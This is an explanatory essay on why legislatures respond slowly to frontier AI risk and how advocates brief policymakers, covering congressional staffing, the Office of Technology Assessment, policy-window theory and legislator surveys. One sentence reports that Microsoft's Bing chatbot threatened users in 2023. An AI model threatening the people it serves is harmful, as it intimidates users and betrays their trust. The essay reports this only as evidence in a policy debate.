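# Educating policymakers about AI risk, and why governments respond slowly to new technology

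## The three claims, and how legislators learn about technology

Policymaker education is organised efforts to teach legislators and their staff about a subject through briefings, hearings, courses, fellowships or written material. In the past few years, researchers, advocacy groups and companies have begun educating policymakers about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier two years ago has usually fallen behind by now, so legislators who want to define frontier AI in a statute need a criterion that officials can measure. They have commonly chosen the amount of computing power a developer used to train the model.

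Briefings on frontier AI mostly raise two dangers. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a model to do harm, for example to break into computer systems or get help with a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The gravest versions involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Part of the worry is that developers train a neural network on large amounts of data instead of programming its behaviour line by line, and they can learn little about why it behaves as it does from looking inside it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, advises briefers to cite a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing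 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers dispute how large these risks are. Some consider extinction a real possibility within decades. Others doubt that current methods lead to systems that dangerous, or think the subject distracts from existing harms such as fraud and discrimination. Some parliamentarians García Martínez met suspected the company heads of hyping AI to attract investors.

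The case for educating legislators about these risks usually runs through three claims:

1. Legislators do not know enough about frontier AI, and briefings can change that and, with it, what legislators do.
2. Legislatures seldom act on a new technology without a triggering crisis, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem.
3. People who want a law should therefore have a usable text ready before the crisis comes.

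Drafting bills in advance is urgent only if legislatures act in short bursts after a shock, when legislators have little time and use whatever text is available. Political scientists call such a moment a policy window. If legislatures instead acted whenever experts persuaded them of a danger, committee staff could draft a bill then, with hearings and several rounds of comment. Even in a policy window, a prepared bill helps only if the crisis resembles the one its drafters had in mind and leaves time to vote. Drafts also become outdated. If technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem, a bill from 2023 may regulate the wrong thing in 2026.

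The claim about briefings also conflicts somewhat with the claim about crises. If briefings were enough, advocates would not have to wait for a disaster. But if legislatures act only after disasters, a briefing in a quiet year can help only later, when something goes wrong and the legislator remembers it or the office knows whom to call. That is a reasonable case for holding briefings, but it is hard to test. A weaker form of the crisis claim appears in the preface to Kornberg and Whitehead's *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* (2026), where Michael Waldman, who heads the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes that reform follows scandal and crisis "often, but not always". He was writing about reforming political institutions, not about technology. Still, if the weaker form is true, a group that prepares only for the day after a disaster may miss chances to get laws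 passed before it.

### From introduction to enactment

In the US Congress, any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to the committee responsible for its subject, whose chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to "mark up" the bill, which means debating and amending it before voting on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. A bill that does must pass both chambers in identical form, and in the Senate most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term expire, and their sponsors have to start again.

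Co-sponsorship and amendments both matter for judging whether a briefing worked. Members can co-sponsor a colleague's bill by publicly signing it. Signing is easy and doesn't oblige anyone to schedule a vote, but researchers can count signatures, which makes them a convenient measure of support. Members can also offer their proposal as an amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation, so a measure that would never get its own vote sometimes becomes law.

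Committees matter less than textbooks suggest. Kornberg and Whitehead describe a Congress in which a small group of party leaders writes many bills and pushes them to a quick vote, often bypassing committees. They add that neither chamber has a central technology committee, so many committees hold hearings on technology but none is responsible for it. A briefing that persuades an ordinary member may therefore gain only a co-sponsor, while one that persuades a committee chair or party leader could decide whether a bill advances.

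In the UK Parliament, the government controls most of the House of Commons timetable, and nearly all major legislation starts as a government bill. A bill goes through a debate on its principle (second reading), a committee stage for detailed amendment, and further stages in each House before royal assent. Members outside the government can introduce private members' bills, but few pass without the government's support. In each session, 20 MPs win priority for their bills in a ballot, the Commons sets aside 13 Fridays for private members' bills, and opponents can often kill a bill by talking until the time runs out. Members of the House of Lords (peers) can also introduce bills, and they can propose amendments to government bills, to which a minister must at least reply.

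In either country, one member can introduce a bill on any day the rules allow. Enacting it takes majorities in two chambers and the consent of whoever controls the timetable. Counts of "AI bills" in a legislature are nearly always counts of bills introduced.

### Who informs a legislator

Legislators cannot study every subject they vote on, and staff do most of the reading. The American figures below come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023), which counted names in the two chambers' staff directories. The averages per senator are the Senate totals divided by 100. The British figures come from García Martínez's description of the offices she dealt with, not from a full count.

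| Office | Staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House member, 2023 | 15 on average, 8.4 of them in Washington | Petersen |
| All House committees, 2023 | 1,170 | Petersen |
| Senator, 2022 | about 42 on average, 25 of them in Washington | Petersen and Wolanin |
| All Senate committees, 2022 | 1,194 | Petersen and Wolanin |
| MP, 2025 | typically 3–5 | García Martínez |
| Member of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature, 2025 | usually 2–4 | García Martínez |
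| Peer, 2025 | often fewer still, sometimes none | García Martínez |

Few of these people work on policy. Many of an MP's staff deal mainly with constituents' problems. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* puts legislative staff at about 21 per cent of total capacity in House members' offices, which in an office of 15 is about three people to cover every subject from farm subsidies to AI. Interns and other temporary staff make up another 19 per cent, and only 13 per cent of House interns since 2009 have stayed or come back. The House has capped each member at 18 permanent staff since 1975, but Kornberg and Whitehead note that an office budget of roughly $1.5 million rarely pays for 18 competitive salaries. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal year 2026 kept the total for these budgets flat at $850 million.

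Committee staff are the people most likely to know a subject in depth, and the House has far fewer of them than it once did. Petersen counted 1,891 in 1977 and 2,233 at the peak in 1992. In his counts, the drop came in a single year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, when a new Republican majority took over. Kornberg and Whitehead report a fall of 35 per cent between 1997 and 2015, but Petersen's counts for those two years are almost the same (1,277 and 1,255). The Senate's committees have about a tenth more staff than in 1977.

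Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers*, asked 26 current and former senior staffers, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones, where they would look for information on a scientific issue. She ranked the sources by how often and how favourably the staffers mentioned them. Party leadership ranked first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues, government services such as the Congressional Research Service (which writes reports for members on request), industry lobbyists, academic scientists, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Staffers often started from their party's position and looked for experts to support it. More than half valued lobbyists, largely because a good one has followed the subject for longer than anyone in the office. Newer staff relied more on the research services and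 internet searches.

Tenth place out of ten is discouraging for a campaign group that wants to brief Congress. But the sample is small, Kirshenbaum recruited it largely through her own contacts, and she asked about industrial chemicals, genetically modified crops and climate change. At least on climate, the parties have long had fixed positions. Outside briefers may have more chance to persuade where a party has not yet taken a position, though her interviews cannot settle that. One Democratic staffer told her that visitors bring in crises all day long and that 95 per cent of them are not real. This may partly explain the appeal of the crisis claim, since an office that discounts every warning can still see an accident on the news.

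Executive agencies also supply information, mainly by testifying at hearings. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, follows 20 policy areas from the 1970s to the 2010s. In stable periods, agency testimony and congressional staff capacity rose together. When an area was suddenly disrupted and one party held both Congress and the presidency, the agencies with the most capacity gained a disproportionate share of access. If that finding holds up, a shock can change which agencies Congress hears from most.

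*Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey of senior congressional staffers. In it, 81 per cent called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with the access they had.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years Congress had an agency dedicated to explaining technology to it, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The idea grew out of complaints that Congress depended on outsiders for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took advice on scientific programmes from the same scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. In the 1972 debate Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. Congress created the OTA that October to give early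 indications of the good and bad effects a technology was likely to have.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how the office worked. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, governed it. The office began a study when a committee chair or the board requested one, or when its director decided to after consulting the board. Its staff relied heavily on outside contractors, and its reports laid out the issues without recommending a policy. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. By its own account in *The OTA Legacy*, its work was deeper and more technical than that of the Congressional Research Service, which gives quick answers on pending legislation, or the General Accounting Office (now the Government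 Accountability Office, GAO), which mainly evaluated existing programmes.

Britain set up a similar office in 1989, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which is still running. It is much smaller than OTA was and mostly publishes short briefings, called POSTnotes, for members of both Houses.

Congress withdrew funding from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed on 29 September 1995. Critics had complained for years that its reports arrived too late for the legislative calendar, and some accused it of bias. The charge that mattered most in the end was that it duplicated other work. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's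 duties.

The history doesn't establish that OTA's closure is the reason Congress struggles with technology, though supporters of a revival tend to treat it that way. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* calls OTA the most obvious missing piece among the bodies that support the legislature. The Congressional Research Service says OTA's work helped to shape laws on energy, health care and national security, but it is reporting admirers' views, and nobody ran a comparison to show which laws Congress would have passed without the office.

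Members of Congress have tried several times to revive OTA, so far without success. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for the office, but the final spending act left it out. That September, two representatives and two senators introduced a bill to revive and improve OTA (Martin, 2019, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, later reported that senators from both parties had introduced the bill again. According to the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again in May 2025, and late that year Representative Mark Takano's office was still planning to reintroduce the legislation. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, so it could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing the board and advisory council that the law describes. But having that legal framework in place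 for three decades has not been enough to bring the office back.

GAO has taken over part of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it opened a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. That arrangement is not secure either. A House appropriations bill proposed to halve GAO's budget and cut the budget of the Library of Congress, which houses the Congressional Research Service, by a tenth, according to an opinion article in The Hill opposing the cuts.

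In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published two draft bills to strengthen Congress's remaining sources of technical advice. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which a study ordered by Congress had recommended in 2019. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's technology office permanent. Its fact sheet includes an email address for members of Congress who want to sponsor the bill.

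## Theories of why law lags and when it changes

Bills that would give Congress more technical advisers are based on the assumption that better-informed legislators would act sooner. Scholars of law and politics have other explanations for why legislation on a new technology comes late, and some think legislating late is often better.

### The pacing problem

In the book chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the law professor Gary Marchant argues that the pacing problem is getting worse because technology is speeding up while the institutions that could oversee it are slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies must complete more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and court cases can take years. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others with no rules at all.

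His most convincing examples are statutes that Congress passed and then failed to update. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare and that manufacturers could keep them out of food. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not do so until 1996. It made a similar mistake with air pollution in 1990, when it set a rising scale of requirements for states that exceeded a particular ozone limit, although the law already required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

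Marchant has less support for the general claim that technology is changing faster than law. He cites exponential growth in transistor counts, DNA sequences, patents and scientific papers, but a chip with twice as many transistors may raise no new legal questions.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the whole picture of a race, because it treats law and technology as two things whose progress someone could measure and compare. Most inventions give lawyers nothing to do. Nobody had to change the law for the electric can opener, and Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. On her account, a technology causes legal trouble when it lets people do something they could not do before. The trouble then takes one or more of four forms:

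- **A need for special laws.** Legislators may want to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity, as they did with railways and in vitro fertilisation.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows how an existing rule applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, an appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's Supreme Court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property.
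- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers who have a disability. As Bennett Moses read it in 2007, it might not protect a healthy worker whose employer learns from a genetic test that she may fall ill later.
- **Obsolescence.** The rule depends on an assumption that is no longer true. The 1958 ban on carcinogenic additives is a good example.

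Only some of these problems need a legislature. A court can decide whether a developer was negligent if a customer used its model to break into a bank. A duty to test models before release probably needs a statute. If a statute covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, an agency could lower that threshold when a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, provided the statute allows it. So a list of AI laws that Congress has not passed overstates how much law is missing. Bennett Moses also argues that even the most careful drafters cannot remove the uncertainty created by changes they did not foresee, which is a problem for anyone writing an AI bill now to introduce later.

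### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem that a faster legislature would not solve. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and both will resist restrictions.

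Governments have controlled some technologies well, which the dilemma, taken literally, would make impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines forty years of environmental and safety regulation to find when they succeeded. They did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators could predict the damage and knew which controls to use. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but competent organisations run a limited number of facilities and can build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble when the way a technology caused harm was new, when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or when its capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined.

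Frontier AI looks like one of the difficult cases. Developers cannot fully explain how their models behave, and customers use the same model for thousands of purposes. But it resembles nuclear power in that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run it.

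Collingridge thought governments could manage the dilemma. He advised them to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice. A government that followed the advice today might avoid making its tax offices and hospitals dependent on a single company's model before anyone knows how that model fails.

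### How a policy window opens

Collingridge explains why it is hard to regulate a technology well. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asks why governments take up some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious. He argues that three things, which he calls streams because each mostly runs on its own, have to come together. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the theory and four decades of additions to it.

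The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should do something about. Officials notice them through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a disaster. The policy stream consists of proposals, which analysts, academics and committee staff work on for years, often before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and what politicians believe the public wants. When all three line up, a policy window opens, usually briefly.

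Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network. The attack makes every legislator aware of AI misuse. An advocacy group already has a bill that would make developers test their models for hacking ability, and a recent election has produced a majority willing to regulate technology companies. If the group persuades a committee chair that its bill is the right response to the attack, the bill may pass. Congress would probably hold hearings and then turn to something else if no bill were ready, and the bill would die in committee without a majority willing to regulate.

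Kingdon called people who do this kind of matching policy entrepreneurs. They invest time, money and reputation in a proposal and look for the moment to push it. He drew on an older theory of organisations in which people often have a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to, so he did not expect the winning proposal to be the one that fits the problem best. Milton Friedman's remark about keeping ideas ready for a crisis rests on a similar observation. Anyone can use an open window. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues that describes the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence which problems get noticed, which solutions look sensible and which politicians have support. After an AI accident, companies could use the window to get a federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

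Herweg and colleagues, whose 2015 model Signé summarises, split the policy window in two because an issue can reach the agenda without leading to a decision. In an agenda window, a problem and a policy idea combine into a proposal. The proposal then needs a decision window, in which its supporters have to find the votes and get past anyone who can block it. This second window matters a great deal in Congress, where a bill can have wide support and still lack 60 votes in the Senate.

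The theory is better at explaining laws after they pass than at predicting them. If a policy window can be identified only by the passage of a law, then the claim that laws pass when windows open cannot be wrong. To test the theory, researchers have to define an open window in advance and then check whether laws follow.

### Focusing events

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event", which he applied to disasters, powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland thought this was too broad to study, and repeated the criticism in a 2018 workshop paper. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the narrower definition Birkland gave in 1997. Under that definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It causes harm or reveals that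 harm could follow, and the harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or group of people.

These events are only "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change anything. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field, but the effect depended on the kind of event and on who was already active in that field. An event tends to matter more where organised groups are ready to use it. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events rarely open a policy window by themselves and that change more often follows a series of them. Even a great deal of attention may not produce a law. After school shootings in the United States, rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem, and Congress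 often passes nothing.

Many of the dangers that briefers describe do not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. A steady rise in what models can do is closer to a statistic than to an event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 falls outside the definition, because it developed over months, experts had expected a pandemic, and it spread everywhere. The pandemic still took up much of Congress's attention, but when they wrote, it had led to little learning that would help with similar threats. An AI-assisted attack on one city's water supply would fit the definition. A near miss might also fit, because the definition covers events that only reveal a possible harm. A dangerous failure that a company discovers in internal testing and keeps secret would not.

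### Long stability, short bursts and fading attention

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why most policies stay the same for years and a few change suddenly. They argue that a small set of officials, interest groups and experts often controls both how people see an issue and who gets to decide on it. While this "policy monopoly" lasts, complaints achieve little. It can break when outsiders describe the issue in a new way or take it to a different committee, court or level of government, and policy may then change a lot in a short time. Political scientists call the theory punctuated equilibrium.

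Frontier AI is too new to have a settled policy monopoly in Congress, where no single committee controls technology policy. That could make it easier for new groups to be heard. But whoever establishes the usual way of talking about AI, whether as an economic race with China, a consumer-protection matter or a danger to human survival, may have an advantage for years. This is a reason to brief legislators early, even for people who expect no law for some time.

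The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention also follows an "issue-attention cycle". Specialists know about a problem for some time before the public does. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that the government can fix things quickly. As people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would pay, many of them lose interest or get discouraged. Attention then shifts to another issue, although any agency or programme created in the meantime often survives. Birkland is more hopeful. As DeLeo and colleagues explain, he thinks an event can lead to laws and changes in attitude that last long after the public has lost interest.

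Anyone with a draft bill has to get it passed before the public starts weighing its drawbacks. If Downs is right, opponents can ask for a commission to study the issue and wait for public interest to fade, so they don't need to win the argument in the first month after an accident.

### Four explanations for inaction on AI

Legislators might fail to act on frontier AI because they do not understand the danger, are busy with other things, lack the staff to write a workable bill, or understand the arguments and disagree. People who want legislation tend to assume the first explanation, but each leads to different predictions.

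| Explanation | Why legislators do not act | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | They do not understand the risk | Briefed legislators do more than unbriefed colleagues even without a crisis, and those who knew least change most |
| Lack of attention | They accept that there is a risk, but other matters seem more urgent | Briefings change what legislators say in surveys but not what they do. Hearings and bills increase after a widely reported incident and fall as coverage fades |
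| Lack of staff capacity | They want to act but have nobody to work out the details | Better-staffed offices and legislatures act first, and offers of draft text and legal help lead to more bills |
| Conflict of interests or values | They disagree about the goal, or fear opponents who would lose by it | Well-informed legislators with a finished bill still divide by party, ideology or local industry. A crisis brings hearings but no law until an election or a deal changes the votes |

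If briefings have no effect, that is evidence against ignorance as the explanation for delay, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right. A law passed after a disaster is even harder to interpret, because a disaster informs legislators, gets their attention and weakens the opposition all at once. An incident that shocked the public but told specialists nothing new would be easier to interpret. If legislators who had already received detailed briefings acted only after such an incident, they had probably lacked attention or political cover rather than knowledge.

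The explanations can also apply at different stages of lawmaking. One legislator may fail to introduce a bill because she has never heard of the problem, while a colleague's bill on the same subject dies because a party leader opposes it. Knowledge will therefore tend to look more important in studies that count co-sponsors than in studies that count laws.

Early research on AI policy gives some support to each of these theories except simple ignorance. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 AI bills in American state legislatures between 2018 and 2022. States where Democrats controlled the government were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states were less likely to adopt them when inflation or unemployment rose. Democrats were keener on bills to protect consumers, while both parties backed bills to attract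 investment. The podcast's host adds that the capacity of state institutions also affected where laws appeared. The party difference looks like conflict, but Parinandi also stresses missing information, since lawmakers found it hard to know what the public wanted. His data end in 2022 and his examples concern issues such as biased hiring software, so the findings may not apply well to the risks of extinction or loss of control.

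Public attention also seems to influence policymakers, but only on some aspects of AI. Signé reports a 2024 study in which Schiff compared social media with the congressional agenda and found that policymakers followed the public's attention to AI in general and to its economic effects, but not to AI ethics. If legislators respond only to aspects they already care about, a campaign that gets people talking about safety may affect Congress less than one about jobs.

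### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers may also decide to wait even when they have been briefed and have the staff. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most capable AI models, and said that any approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". People have argued at length about whether he was being prudent or making an excuse.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the problem the "evidence dilemma" in its 2025 edition and returned to it in 2026. AI capabilities can improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may act too late. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timetable. The 2025 edition mentioned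 some arrangements that could make the choice easier, such as safety measures that apply only once new evidence of a risk appears, or a requirement that developers show evidence of safety before they release a model. A legislator still cannot tell from the dilemma alone which mistake would be worse.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting will not produce the evidence sceptics ask for. AI companies do much of the research and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A technology that has not yet had a serious accident may still have one. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

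Casper and his co-authors therefore separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on some use of a model. Duties to register large models, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers are examples of the second kind, which they call process regulation. They say ignorance is a reason to pass these rules, because the rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, and by their count the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government AI institute, as of February 2025.

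This is a good answer to people who ask for more evidence and oppose every means of collecting it. Other parts of the paper are less convincing. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with those of tobacco and oil companies, which used doubt to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking, but someone with a financial interest in delay can still be right that the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of registering some companies unnecessarily "practically negligible" without estimating what registration would cost, and all 15 measures together would involve much more than registration. Gathering information may not be enough if the gravest risks are real and close.

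Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known opponents of acting on predictions of catastrophe. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to learn from. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that although inventors may move fast, hospitals, banks and factories take decades to reorganise around an invention, which gives people time to notice problems and deal with them. They want governments to make society more resilient and to reduce uncertainty, partly by monitoring how AI is used and fails. They warn that strict limits on who may build powerful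 AI would concentrate it in a few hands.

Their position on collecting information is therefore close to that of Casper and his co-authors. Their account of slow adoption is persuasive for harms that come with adoption, such as lost jobs or bad medical decisions, but much less so for harms that don't require it. One group with a capable model could attack a power grid while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the software. Nobody can claim that the probability of a catastrophe is low if it can't be estimated.

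Adam Thierer, a longtime advocate of light regulation, goes further and defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies by default and governments should step in only when there is a strong case that serious harm will result. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), he calls the pacing problem "the great equalizer" in debates about technology because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. On this view, a slow legislature has an advantage because it cannot ban something useful in a panic and can see how people use a technology before acting. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues from history that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protected established firms and discouraged experiments. It recommends relying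 instead on the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case.

Marchant's own examples support this side more than his. In the ban on carcinogenic additives, for example, Congress wrote an early understanding of a risk into a statute and then left it there for 38 years. However, the historical argument depends heavily on which technologies one picks. Someone who started with asbestos and leaded petrol instead of the printing press would conclude that governments waited too long. The common law also mostly applies after the damage, when a victim sues. If an accident is large enough, the company will not have the money to pay, and a company that knows this has less reason to be careful.

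Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm from legislating too early or too late would be harder to undo. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. That worked tolerably well because most of the damage was gradual and the environment could withstand it. People who expect AI's harms to be similar can wait for better evidence, but those who think one failure could kill millions cannot, even if they agree that an early law would probably contain mistakes. An expiry date would limit how long those mistakes last, but a deadlocked Congress might also let a good law lapse.

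## Surveys of what legislators know and think about AI

Surveying legislators is one way to find out whether they fail to act on AI because they do not understand it. Two academic surveys of American officials, one of state legislators and one of local officials, come close to doing this. Both rely on self-reports and neither included a factual test, so a legislator who claims to have heard a lot about AI may still be wrong about how it works. ControlAI has estimated how familiar British parliamentarians are with AI, but it based the estimate on its own meetings, not on a questionnaire.

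### State legislators in 2021 and 2022

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) reports on a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment. Only 129 offices took part, about 2 per cent of those invited. They came from 44 states, and staff could answer for their legislator. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. No offices took part from California, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

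The questionnaire took a few minutes. Respondents rated how much they had heard about AI, chose between pairs of opposing statements, ranked the groups that policymakers should listen to, and weighed the risks and benefits of five uses of AI. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and its examples of AI included spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. No question dealt with extinction or loss of control.

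Respondents were asked whether it was too soon to regulate AI or too risky to wait, and 65 per cent said it was too risky to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96 per cent) agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but that statement is hard to disagree with. The parties differed more over who should manage AI and over some particular uses.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
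| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
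| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so even if it had been random, each percentage for Democrats could be off by around 15 points. The gaps on weapons, policing and formal regulation are probably real, but the smaller ones may be due to chance.

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. This matters for efforts to get Congress more technical advisers, because the idea sounds neutral but many Republicans may hear it as a proposal for bigger government. Republicans ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second. Academics did better here than in Kirshenbaum's interviews with congressional staffers, but the list left out party leaders and committee staff, and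 the question was whom policymakers should listen to, not whom they actually call.

### How a bipartisan issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also studied five AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022, using hearings, speeches and votes.

Idaho's law covered algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the algorithms were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, and the bill narrowly passed out of committee. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect the tools. The legislature passed this version unanimously. The head of a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, played a central part in drafting the bill.

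In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. Two years later, the legislature considered an amendment for employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. It would require these employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and of the people they hired. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

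Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. In 2022 the same legislature temporarily barred police and public schools from buying more facial recognition tools, and some Republicans voted for that bill. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses, both from the security technology industry, opposed it.

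Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an AI bill can set off a partisan fight in four ways. Its supporters may describe the problem in terms the parties already argue about, such as race. They may propose a remedy that Republicans see as heavy-handed. The bill may attract familiar opponents, such as business associations and civil rights groups. It may also belong to an area of policy where the parties have long disagreed. Advocates can sometimes avoid a partisan fight by attaching AI to a less contentious area, a tactic the paper calls "subsystem shopping".

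The Idaho and Illinois cases support this account well, because in each state the argument changed when the bill's text changed. The Colorado comparison is weaker evidence. Academic testimony may have helped the 2022 bill, but Republicans might have voted differently on the two bills even without it, because the 2022 bill restricted public bodies and the 2021 law regulated private companies. All five bills became law, so these cases cannot show how often party conflict stops a bill from passing.

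On this account, loss of control should be fairly well suited to bipartisan work, since it is a new issue that isn't associated with either party. A requirement to disclose safety tests might keep bipartisan support, but a licensing agency probably would not. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak measures can hide disagreement about what should come next. Some Democrats may accept a notification rule as a first step toward stricter regulation, while some Republicans may accept it in the hope of preventing stricter regulation.

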